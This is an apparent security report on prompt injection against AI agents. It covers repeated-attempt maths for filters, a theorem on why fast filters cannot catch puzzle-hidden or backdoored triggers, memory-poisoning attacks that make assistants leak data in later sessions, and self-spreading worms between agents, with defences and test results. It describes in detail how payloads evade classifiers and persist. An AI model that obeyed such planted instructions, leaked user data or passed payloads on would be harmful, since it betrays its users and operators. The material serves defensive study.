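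The figures for the Claude models come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. This result doesn't establish that the true success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true rate of 2.3% would still have about a 5% chance of producing no successes. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

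Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model was Anthropic's most robust yet on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Companies that use older models can reduce their risk considerably by replacing them with newer ones. It is less clear how much a low failure rate helps when an attacker can keep trying.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

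Let q be the probability that a filter misses one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts gets through is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a filter misses 1% of attempts, the probability that at least one of 300 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. To keep that probability below 5%, the filter could miss no more than about 1 attempt in 5,850. An attacker can easily make 300 attempts by email, because emails cost almost nothing to send.

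The same formula shows how much a more resistant model helps. An attacker would need about 1,425 independent attempts for a 95% chance of success against GPT-6 Astra, where 0.21% of attempts succeed, compared with 78 against GPT-5.6 Sol, where 3.77% do.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attacker sends the same email 300 times, a classifier that blocks the first copy will normally block the other 299, because it gives the same text the same score. Some tasks are also easier to attack than others. Suppose a filter misses 2% of attempts on half of all tasks and none on the other half. Its average miss rate is 1%, but at least one of 300 attempts would succeed on only about half of the tasks.

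Published results show this effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives similar figures from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. The last column below shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

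| Model | Attempts | Measured success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |

The formula works fairly well for 10 attempts but greatly overstates the risk after 100 or more. In some scenarios, almost everything the attackers tried apparently failed. Even so, repeated attempts raised the success rate against Opus 4.5 from about 1 in 21 to nearly 2 in 3. The setting also mattered. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment.

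The independence assumption can also fail in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, so the formula may understate the risk. And if many companies use the same filter, a text that gets past it at one company will probably get past it at the others, even if the filter has had an excellent record at each.

### A theoretical limit on filtering

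Building a better filter may not fix these failures. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that for some models no fast filter can work. Shafi Goldwasser worked on both this paper and the earlier proof that some backdoors are undetectable.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that someone can lock quickly but that takes a long time to open. In the standard version, the creator multiplies two large secret primes to get a number N. To open the puzzle, the solver has to compute

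2^(2^t) mod N

which means starting with 2, squaring it t times and keeping only the remainder after division by N each time. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The creator knows the two primes and can use them to take a shortcut.

Ball and colleagues hide such a puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. When a program writes text, it makes many choices between words at random, and a puzzle can take the place of those random choices without making the text look unusual. The researchers then construct a model, M′, that recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the harmful instruction inside. A filter that runs much faster than M′ doesn't have time to open the puzzle. For every such filter F, the difference

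| Pr[F flags an innocent prompt] − Pr[F flags a harmful prompt] |

is negligible. If the filter passes nearly all innocent prompts, it must therefore pass nearly all of these harmful ones.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle in, and that the filter's developer can test the model's responses but the working filter has no access to the model's weights. Most importantly, it assumes that the filter is much faster than the model. Most filters are, since speed is one of the main reasons to use them.

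A company could try to get around the theorem by using a judge as powerful as the agent's own model. Ball and colleagues object that a company with a trustworthy model of that strength could use it to do the work instead of the untrusted one. This objection doesn't always hold in practice, because a judge can run without tools, passwords or memory. An attack that fools such a judge does less direct damage than one that controls the agent.

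Two further theorems cover stronger filters, including any that run in polynomial time. In these, the model cooperates with the attacker using a cryptographic key. The model in effect has a backdoor, and no efficient filter can tell its trigger prompt from an ordinary one. If someone planted this behaviour in the office assistant's adapter, the company could not rely on a prompt filter to catch the trigger. Ball and colleagues also prove related limits for filters that check the model's answers and for filters that rewrite prompts.

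The results apply less widely in practice than the paper's title suggests. They show that for some models, every fast filter fails, but the researchers acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. An ordinary model doesn't search its input for hidden puzzles. The theorems therefore don't estimate how often a filter will miss a malicious email, and they don't rule out a filter that works well for a particular model. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks later. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that seemed artificial until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. For now, though, attackers have little need for cryptography, since EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier with ordinary business English.

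### What filters do well

Filters remain useful because many attackers are neither skilled nor persistent. Someone who copies a known payload into thousands of web pages isn't adapting it to each company's defences, so a filter trained on similar payloads has a good chance of stopping it. Nasr and colleagues defeated every filter they tested but still recommend filters as a limited part of a wider defence. Filters are also easy to install and don't require changing the model.

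Good safeguards can also make adaptive attacks succeed less often. Anthropic tested its Claude for Chrome browser extension against an attacker that combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No added safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
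| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards stopped between 5% and 22% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the improved ones stopped 80% or more. Safeguards can include more than filters, so these results may not be due to filtering alone. With the improved safeguards, even the weakest model did better than Opus 4.5 did without them.

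Safeguards can help less against a very persistent attacker. In VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6, they lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a much smaller proportional reduction than in the browser test. The two tests used different models and settings, so they don't show exactly how fast the benefit shrinks as attempts increase.

Stronger judges can also catch attacks that small classifiers miss. *STACK* compared ShieldGemma, which Google trained specifically as a safety filter, with a general language model given instructions and a few examples. The general model did better across three kinds of attack and reduced the success rate to 0% on one set of dangerous requests, but an attack designed for layered defences then succeeded 71% of the time on the same set. The test concerned users seeking dangerous information, whereas a judge that looks for injections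 also has to work out who may give the agent instructions.

Filters also alert the company to attacks, a benefit that a success rate doesn't measure. If a filter misses 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker will set it off 99 times, on average, before getting through. Each alert gives the company a chance to block the sender, warn employees or disconnect the assistant from email. The attacker can set off fewer alerts at any one company by practising on another copy of the filter or spreading attempts across many companies. If the filter only records alerts and nobody reads them, the company gets no benefit from it.

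## How can a payload wait in an agent's memory?

Persistent memory, the notes an agent keeps between sessions, saves employees from repeating their preferences or explaining the same project every week. It also lets a payload outlast the document that carried it.

### From a document to a later email

Suppose an attacker takes over the cleaning company's email account and sends an updated contract. The attacker has added a paragraph requiring reports about the building to also go to an outside records office, at an address the attacker controls. An employee asks the office assistant to read the contract and remember anything important about the supplier. The assistant saves a note about the records office. It sends nothing, the session ends, and the harness clears the prompt.

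A month later, the employee asks the assistant to email the facilities manager a report on the building's alarm system. The harness looks for notes related to the request and adds the one about the records office to the prompt. The assistant then sends the report to both the manager and the attacker.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide this kind of attack into three steps. The agent has to save the false memory, retrieve it in a later session and let it influence what it does:

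P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(used, if retrieved)

A defence has to bring only one of these probabilities close to zero.

Saving the note need not look suspicious, because the assistant is supposed to remember rules about suppliers. The note may also look more innocent than the document did. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that an agent rewrites what it reads in its own words, so the note resembles any other memory. Many agents later merge their notes into shorter summaries. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this can remove the source and the openly malicious wording but keep the instruction.

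The later request is an ordinary one from an employee, so a filter on that request won't detect the attack. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) notes that the harness often places memories in the system prompt, which models learn to trust more than tool results. Watching for a suspicious sequence of actions is also unreliable. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) cites related work on detecting an agent that reads its memory and then sends something. Harmless tasks produce the same sequence, and the false-alarm rate was 24.7% to 57.6%, depending on the model.

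Replacing the model doesn't remove the payload, because the notes are in a database outside the weights. The new model will read the same notes and may be more likely to follow them. In Leong's tests, GPT-5 sent data to the attacker in 1 of 10 runs, and its successor GPT-5.1 did so in all 10. Leong did not demonstrate one model acting on a note that another had saved.

Early studies assumed an attacker with more access than this. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory or document store. In MINJA (2025), the attacker was a user whose ordinary-looking questions led the agent to save malicious records. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports attack success rates of at least 80% for AgentPoison, with under 0.1% of entries poisoned, and 76.8% for MINJA. Someone attacking the office assistant would usually have neither kind of access, so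 studies where the attacker can only supply a document or an email are more relevant.

### Six defences against one attack

Leong compared six defences against this kind of delayed attack. Each attack had four sessions. In the first, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules in a document store and save them. The store contained two malicious documents. One was a false compliance memo that told the agent to forward outgoing email to the attacker's address. Two ordinary sessions followed. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its saved policies and draft a project update. The attack succeeded if the agent sent an email to the attacker.

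Leong tested nine open-weight models with each defence and with none, running each combination 40 times with an attack and 40 times without, for a total of 5,040 runs. The models saved something in every attack run, so the experiment tested only whether a defence could stop them from acting on it later.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success, seven models | Attack success, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
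| None | | 99.6% | 88.6% |
| Relevance filter | Removes irrelevant parts of the user's message | 100% | 88.9% |
| Input classifier | Looks for attacks in the user's message | 100% | 88.9% |
| Retrieval classifier | Looks for attacks in retrieved documents | 100% | 88.9% |
| Small judge model | Reads retrieved documents and judges them | 100% | 88.9% |
| Prompt hardening | Adds security rules to the system prompt | 100% | 77.8% |
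| Recall removal | Takes away the tool that reads saved notes | 0% | 11.1% |

The seven-model column is more reliable because it leaves out two models that behaved differently when Leong retested them on the same machine.

The first two filters failed because of an uninspected route. They examined the user's message, but the payload came from the document store.

The retrieval classifier and the small judge each received the malicious memo in all 360 of their attack runs and never flagged it. Leong had built the classifier from only 60 examples, and the judge had 1.5 billion parameters. A judge with 7 billion parameters also let the malicious documents through every time.

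Larger models did much better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged the memo in all 50 trials and flagged no harmless document in another 50, so a strong judge may be able to stop this attack before the agent saves anything. But the trials used only one malicious memo and ten harmless documents, and Leong did not test these judges inside a working agent.

The hardened prompt included a rule against sending email to any address the user had not given in the current session. All seven models broke this rule in every run. In a separate experiment, however, GPT-5.1 followed a similar rule in all 50 runs, while GPT-4.1-mini ignored it in all 50.

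### Finding the rule again

Removing the recall tool leaves the malicious document in place. When Leong tested this defence on models hosted by Amazon, three of them found the rule again by searching the document store. Mistral Large 3 then sent data to the attacker in 39 of 40 runs, gpt-oss-120b in 22 and GLM-5 in 13.

GPT-5.1 did the same in 74 of 99 runs when Leong removed the recall tool only for the last session. When Leong also removed the document search, neither GPT-5.1 nor GPT-4.1-mini leaked anything in 905 runs. In a third variant, Leong kept the recall tool but made it return nothing. Neither model searched the documents in 295 runs, so an empty answer worked better than a missing recall tool. These runs took place before a fault in the experiment's memory tool was fixed, so the exact rates are uncertain.

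How much removing recall would limit an agent's usefulness is also uncertain. Leong measured this only on a task that didn't need saved notes, where the models still attempted the work every time. An office assistant that can't read its notes would lose most of the benefit of keeping them.

### Hosted models

Leong also attacked 29 models through services run by their developers or by cloud providers, without any of the six defences. Seven sent data to the attacker in at least 9 of 10 runs, 11 did so less often, and 11 never did. These results come from October 2026, after Leong fixed the faulty memory tool. The tool had been discarding the attacker's rule, which made the models look safer than they were.

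A score of zero didn't always mean a model was safe. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs each, but they sent almost no email at all. The request was only for a draft and included no news to put in it. When Leong provided the content and asked the agent to send the email, GPT-5.4 leaked data in 20 of 20 runs, Haiku 4.5 in 6 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 5.

The attack's success seemed to depend on what the model had written in its memory. For Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack succeeded in 11 of the 17 follow-up runs in which the note was a plain instruction to forward email. It never succeeded in the other 23, where the memory held a warning, a reminder to verify the rule or no mention of the address. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 rarely saved the attacker's address, and only as part of a security warning.

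Leong's experiments are better evidence of where a defence has to act than of how often real attacks would work. The tools were simulated. Leong chose the nine open-weight models because they had proved vulnerable in an earlier screening of 18, and six of the nine belong to the Qwen family. Leong tested one payload design, in a scenario where the user had asked the agent to save compliance rules. Almost every combination of model and defence gave the same result in all 40 runs, so the evidence is closer to nine observations per defence than to 360.

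### Attacks that adapt to the memory system

Leong's payload was fixed, but two other studies used automated attackers that revised their text until it worked. Pulipaka and colleagues looked for a single template that could plant many false memories from many kinds of document. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning.

When the model controlled its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, and 91.5% of those meant to change what an agent did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of the first kind and 6.5% of the second. The memory system then retrieved at least 90% of the planted memories when a later request was on a related topic, but at most 18% when it wasn't. When Sonnet 4.6 retrieved a relevant memory about how to act, it followed the memory 60% of the time, so its main protection was that it seldom saved such memories. Multiplying its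 rates for the three steps gives an overall success rate of about 4%. Across all the models, the measured success rate for related requests that involved actions ranged from 3% to 66%.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested several ways of telling the model not to save memories from outside documents. With an automatically refined warning, Kimi K2.6's rate of saving false memories about preferences and beliefs fell from 95% to 6.2%, but it rose to 64.6% when an attacker adapted to the warning. Marking outside text as untrusted and adding a simpler warning kept Kimi's rate at about 3%, even against the adaptive attacker. With the same combination, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was still 56% or more.

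In the same study, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations scored above 0.95 at separating poisoned documents from clean ones, where 0.5 is chance. A company could use this method only with a model whose activations it can read, which rules out most hosted models.

Piet and colleagues studied an email assistant that saves a payload from a single email and leaks the user's data when the user later mentions a sensitive topic, such as taxes or health. They tested four kinds of memory. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% of the time against GPT-5-mini. The success rate did not steadily decline as the number of sessions grew.

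The attacker optimised the email separately for each defence. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory that stores past conversations and searches them. The last column is the average success rate across seven kinds of ordinary task.

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% |
| Save only what the user writes | 5% | 89% |
| Save nothing in a session that reads email | 5% | 71% |
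| Limit each stored passage to 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
| Block sending after contact with untrusted text | 0% | 71% |
| No memory at all | 5% | 18% |

The two restrictions on saving worked well. The attack still succeeded 5% of the time, probably one test case in 20, but this may not be due to memory, since the attack did equally well without any memory. The restrictions also caused large losses on particular tasks, which the average doesn't show. If the assistant saves only the user's words, it forgets its own earlier answers, and its success at recalling them fell from 95% to 25%. If it saves nothing while reading email, it can't remember a new phone number that a supplier sends. Blocking the sending restricts the assistant's actions, so it can work even when the payload is already in memory.

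### Demonstrations on real products

Researchers have planted memories in several commercial products. Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents and described an attack on it in *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025). Bedrock can summarise each session and add the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year.

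In a Unit 42 demonstration, a user gave an assistant a link to a web page with hidden text. The assistant answered the user's question normally, but the hidden text influenced the summary it saved to memory at the end of the session. In later sessions, the assistant secretly sent the user's conversation history to an outside server. Amazon replied that its Guardrails filter provides effective protection. Unit 42 had left that filter off, so the demonstration doesn't show whether it would have caught this page.

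Piet and colleagues list earlier demonstrated attacks on the memories of ChatGPT and Gemini, and say that developers have usually patched such attacks soon after they surfaced. Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 of their attacks on each of three public chat websites, and planted a false memory 24 times in ChatGPT, 24 in Claude and 22 in Kimi. They chose attacks that had already worked in their own tests, so an average attack would succeed less often.

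### Recording where each memory came from

A harness can record the source, or provenance, of every memory. The employee's own statements count as trusted, and anything the agent writes after reading an outside document counts as untrusted. This doesn't require anyone to recognise malicious wording. The harness has to keep this record separate from the note's text, because a source written in the text could disappear in the next summary.

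*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with six recent models acting as a back-office assistant. Each model faced 150 planted memories. In one version, the model could see each memory's label but was free to ignore it. In another, the harness enforced the labels, so an untrusted memory couldn't lead to a payment or an outgoing message unless the user confirmed it.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
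|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The labels alone nearly stopped the attack on four models but had little effect on Llama. With enforcement, the attack succeeded only when the simulated user approved a false detail, which Motwani set to happen 10% of the time. When the user approved half of the false details, the success rate against Llama rose to 15%.

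Legitimate information can also require the user's involvement, because the harness can't distinguish a real supplier's email about a new bank account number from a fraudulent one. With no attacker present, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89% to 100% before. Each useful fact from outside required one question or confirmation, after which the assistant treated it as the user's own statement. An office assistant that deals with the same 20 suppliers every month would therefore ask many questions at first and few later.

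Motwani's planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence. The simulated user always knew the right answer, whereas a real employee might check the bank account number against the fraudulent email.

A label's wording may matter as well. Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, tested a false memory that the user had already approved a malicious tool. A warning on the tool had cut the rate at which the agent went along with the attack from 90.6% to 9.4%, but the false memory raised it to 61.7%. Adding a statement that past records were unverified and did not authorise anything lowered it to 4.4%. In Leong's experiments, by contrast, marking a recalled note only as "not validated" had no effect on GPT-5.1 or GPT-4.1-mini. Han's statement also ruled out treating the memory as authorisation, which may explain the difference, although the models and attacks differed too.

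The harness can also use provenance to help decide which memories to retrieve, but this is hard to tune. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a system that applied a penalty of 0.245 to the search scores of untrusted memories, while a perfect match in meaning was worth only 0.45. So an untrusted fact could hardly ever outrank a moderately relevant trusted one, even when it was the fact the user needed.

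### Screening, cleaning and expiry

A company can instead screen the text of each memory, with mixed results. The screen in *Utility Under Attack* blocked none of 360 poisoned memories, and a keyword filter made no difference in Motwani's tests. False facts, such as a wrong account number, contain no suspicious words for a filter to catch. Screening with a language model did better in *HEAMS* (2026), which tested 360 attacks on a memory system called MilaMem. Without screening, 60% of the answers followed the poisoned memory, compared with 11.4% when a language model checked memories both before saving and after retrieval.

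Such checks add little computation but can withhold useful information. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four memory defences on ordinary conversations with no attacks. One defence used a language model to review each retrieved memory, which increased the text the models processed by 3%. It dropped 2.2% of the memories, affecting 14.9% of the questions. An audit of 50 dropped memories found a good reason for dropping only two. The agent's accuracy did not measurably change, probably because most of the dropped memories weren't essential to the answer.

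Another method cleans a memory as the agent recalls it. Leong's version removed forwarding instructions and any email address that the user hadn't mentioned in the current message. This cut attack success from 100% to 0% on three models, which could still use their notes. But it would also remove the address of a legitimate contact the user had asked the assistant to remember. Leong's version did not clean text from the document store, and Leong warns that an attacker who knew the rules could disguise the address.

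Expiry limits how long a payload can wait. In Motwani's test, untrusted memories expired after 20 sessions, which would have defeated a payload that needed to survive for 100. Expiry also contributed to the loss of legitimate details, which were missing for 1% to 7% of requests. A short limit suits temporary information such as a delivery date, but the details of an annual contract need a longer limit or an employee's confirmation.

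### Repairing a poisoned memory

Removing a payload without losing useful memories is difficult. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of model, harness and memory system. The malicious memory persisted in 84.2% of cases and caused the intended harm in 50.3%. In 56.1% of the successfully poisoned cases, agents asked to clean up removed the malicious memory and kept every harmless one they needed.

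Deleting one note may not be enough to remove the payload. Four of the models Leong tested saved it under more than one name in nearly every undefended run, so someone could delete the false rule and leave the attacker's address behind. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a payload can return from summaries, search indexes or copies.

Provenance labels make these traces easier to find. When Motwani withdrew the malicious documents at the end of each run, the labelled systems deleted every memory that came from those documents. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the saved payloads remained. The labels covered whole sessions, so a system could also delete a correct note because the agent had read a malicious document in the same session. Motwani did not measure how many legitimate memories the systems deleted.

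*memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways of repairing a store with 30 poisoned entries, using a score that counts both kinds of failure:

Score = H(share of poison removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to reappearance

Here H is the harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low. Doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while a detector that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036.

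Cleaning an agent's memory may not undo the damage if the agent has already used the false information in later work. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had recorded the wrong name for a button. Deleting the poisoned memories did not restore the right answer, and neither did a full reset, which also removed useful context. The agent recovered only after repeating the steps that had depended on the error.

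For the office assistant, the company should first remove the false contract from the document store, or the assistant could read it and save the rule again. The company can then delete the notes and summaries that came from the contract and check any work that relied on them. If the harness didn't record where the notes and summaries came from, the safest option is to restore a copy of the memory from before the contract arrived. The company would need to know when that was, and it would lose everything the assistant had learned since the copy was made.

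## Can one agent pass a payload to another?

Agents have passed payloads to one another in many laboratory tests, sometimes through long chains. Cleaning one agent may then achieve little, because another can send the payload back. When a payload makes each agent pass it on, security researchers call it a worm, after the self-copying programs that have spread between computers since the 1980s.

### Routes between agents

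Suppose a company's invoice agent reads a supplier's invoice that contains an instruction to send building reports to an outside address. The invoice agent might repeat the instruction in a message to another agent, the office assistant. It might save the instruction in a memory that both agents use, or in a shared file such as a list of supplier contacts. It might also recommend a skill that contains the payload, which the office assistant then installs.

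The office assistant has good reason to trust the invoice agent, because the two can't divide work unless each acts on what the other sends. Unlike a stranger's email, a message from the invoice agent looks like it came from the finance department, even if the supplier wrote the important sentence. The office assistant can't check where that sentence came from unless the harness records it.

How the harness presents the sender also affects whether a payload spreads. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that agents persuade one another to adopt and pass on. When the researchers told agents that the messages came through a social network, the agents became more suspicious and the infection rate fell substantially.

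### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a well-known early example called Morris II. It targets email assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve them when drafting new ones. The attacker sends one email, which the assistant stores and later retrieves as background for an unrelated reply. The assistant then copies the payload and some of the user's private details into the draft. If the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it and the cycle repeats.

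The harm is that the user's ordinary contacts see the private details. The attacker doesn't receive them, because the payload affects only the text of the email, not where it is sent.

Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on an assistant they had built, using 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, a former energy company. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails as background, the whole attack worked in about one in five of the replies and expanded drafts it wrote. In a separate test that assumed the assistant had retrieved the payload, more than 90% of copies still worked up to the 11th hop, or transfer to a new assistant. By the 20th hop, this had fallen to between 40% and 80%.

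A revised version of the study appeared at a major security conference in 2025. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) reports that each infected assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days. The 2024 tests used models that are now old. The copied text was visible in the draft, so a user might have noticed it before sending, but an assistant that sends email without review lacks that protection.

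The 2024 study also introduced a detector, the Virtual Donkey, which compares each draft with the emails the assistant read. Because the worm has to copy itself, an infected draft repeats long stretches of an earlier email. The detector caught all the infected drafts in the test data and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an assistant that wrote 20 emails a day would trigger a false alarm about every three days.

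The detector did less well on a different collection of emails, scoring between 0.79 and 0.97 (0.5 is chance) depending on the similarity measure. Cohen and colleagues did not test it against adaptive attackers. The detector also relies on the worm copying its text closely, which some later worms don't need to do.

### AgentWorm

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm on the unmodified release of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with more than 40,000 active installations. The tests ran on a private network, and the payload reached each agent through a web page, a recommended skill or a direct message. An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the payload in a settings file that it reads at every start, carried it out after a restart, and passed it on in a later conversation.

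The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. The rate ranged from 40% for agents running Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for those running MiniMax-M2.5. Skills were the most effective route, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages.

The infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target, which raised the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%.

The researchers also followed the worm for up to five hops. It travelled an average of 4.8 hops through skills and 4.1 through web pages, since both carry the same text to every agent. It averaged only 3.0 hops through direct messages, because each agent reworded the instructions and made them vaguer. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw a similar effect in chains of up to ten hops, where agents often kept passing a message on after its original ideology had become milder.

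The problem extends beyond OpenClaw. An adapted version of the worm succeeded in 57% of trials on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework with its own skill scanner. The scanner had blocked the original payloads every time, but it passed the adapted ones.

### Why warnings gave such different results

Zhang and colleagues tested three levels of written warning, drawn from advice that OpenClaw users had published. The first told the agent to be generally careful. The second added that outside text is data, not instructions. The third also told the agent not to change its own settings files at an outsider's request. The table shows the attack success rate for four of the five models.

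| Route | No warning | General caution | Outside text is data | Protect settings files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 54% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Recommended skill | 81% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Direct message | 59% | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| All routes | 65% | 55% | 53% | 37% |

Even the strongest warning cut the overall attack success rate only from 65% to 37%. Warnings most often failed because the agent read the warning and the payload from the same file and gave them equal authority. The agent often followed the payload because it contained concrete steps. Each condition had only five trials per model, so the apparent rise for skills between the first and second warnings may be chance.

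Papadopoulos and colleagues got a far better result by adding a paragraph to the agent's standing instructions describing patterns of thought that promote their own spread. This made the agents almost completely immune, and it still worked when the researchers tried to develop new payloads against it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the payload.

Several differences could explain the gap. The successful warning described self-spreading messages directly, while the *AgentWorm* warnings covered outside instructions in general. The two studies also used different models, and in *Mind Viruses* the payload came through conversation, not a skill. Nobody has tested both warnings under the same conditions, so a company shouldn't assume that a short warning will protect its agents.

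Susceptibility also depends on the model, though newer models aren't always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of the payloads that told agents to take an action, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted nearly all of them. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

### How a blocked agent can still be a carrier

An agent can pass on a payload it cannot carry out itself. Suppose the company stops the office assistant from emailing unknown addresses. The false rule about building reports can no longer make the assistant leak anything, but the assistant can still copy the rule into the shared list of supplier contacts. Another agent with permission to send outside email may then read the list and follow the rule.

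Zhang and colleagues measured this by turning on OpenClaw's own security controls. One control restricts the commands an agent can run on the computer. Another, called a sandbox, runs the agent's tools in an isolated environment and discards any changes to its settings files when the session ends.

| Stage | No added control | Commands restricted | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent saved the payload | 79% | 75% | 0% |
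| Agent carried it out | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent passed it on | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| All three | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands reduced the overall success rate to zero, but only because an attack had to complete all three stages to count as a success. The agents still saved the payload and passed it on nearly as often as before. An operator who looked only for harmful commands would see none while the payload kept reaching other agents.

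The sandbox stopped the full chain in every case tested because the payload never reached the real settings file. The researchers checked whether the agent passed on the payload in a new conversation, after the sandbox had discarded the changes, so the result doesn't rule out an agent repeating the payload in the same conversation where it received it. The protection would also fail if a flaw let the payload escape the sandbox.

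Few operators seem to use the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and none had it turned on. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but the sample included 14 active deployments.

A less drastic measure is to stop agents from editing the files that the harness adds to their system prompts. In one *Mind Viruses* experiment, agents that had saved the payload in such a file infected the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that had saved it elsewhere infected the next agent only 17% of the time, mostly because they never mentioned the payload.

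A company can also limit what agents send each other. It might let the invoice agent send the office assistant only an invoice number, an amount and a due date, and have the harness reject anything else. The invoice agent then can't pass on an instruction to forward reports, although the amount could still be false. This works best for routine exchanges, since agents that collaborate on open-ended work need to write more freely.

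### How spread between two groups can sustain itself

Whether a payload keeps spreading depends on how many new agents each carrier infects, on average, before someone cleans it. The number of carriers tends to grow if that average is above one, and the spread tends to die out if it is below one.

Zhang and colleagues estimated how many new infections each carrier causes per round by multiplying the success rate by the number of agents it contacts. With five contacts per round, a success rate of 84% gives 4.2 new infections, and even 40% gives 2. They projected that if operators cleaned half of the infected agents in every round, 37% to 58% of a population of 40,000 agents would still be infected in the long run. They assumed that all agents are alike and that the laboratory success rates hold in real use, so the projection is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

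A payload can keep spreading between two groups of agents even if it would die out in either group alone. Matsuoka illustrates this with a group of networked agents, which write messages and shared files, and a group of more isolated agents, which use some of what the first group produces. The numbers are invented. Each row shows how many new carriers one existing carrier creates, on average, before someone removes it.

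| | New networked carriers | New isolated carriers |
|---|---|---|
| One networked carrier | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| One isolated carrier | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Each carrier creates an average of 0.75 new carriers within the networked group and 0.45 within the isolated group. A company that tested the groups separately would conclude that the payload dies out in both.

The danger comes from infection passing back and forth between the two groups. One networked carrier infects 0.75 others in its own group, those infect 0.75² more, and so on. Counting the original, that makes 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 networked carriers. Together they infect 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated agents. Spread within the isolated group turns these into 1.6 / (1 − 0.45), or about 2.9 carriers, which infect 2.9 × 0.55, or about 1.6, networked agents. One networked carrier therefore leads to 1.6 new ones through the isolated group, so the spread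 sustains itself.

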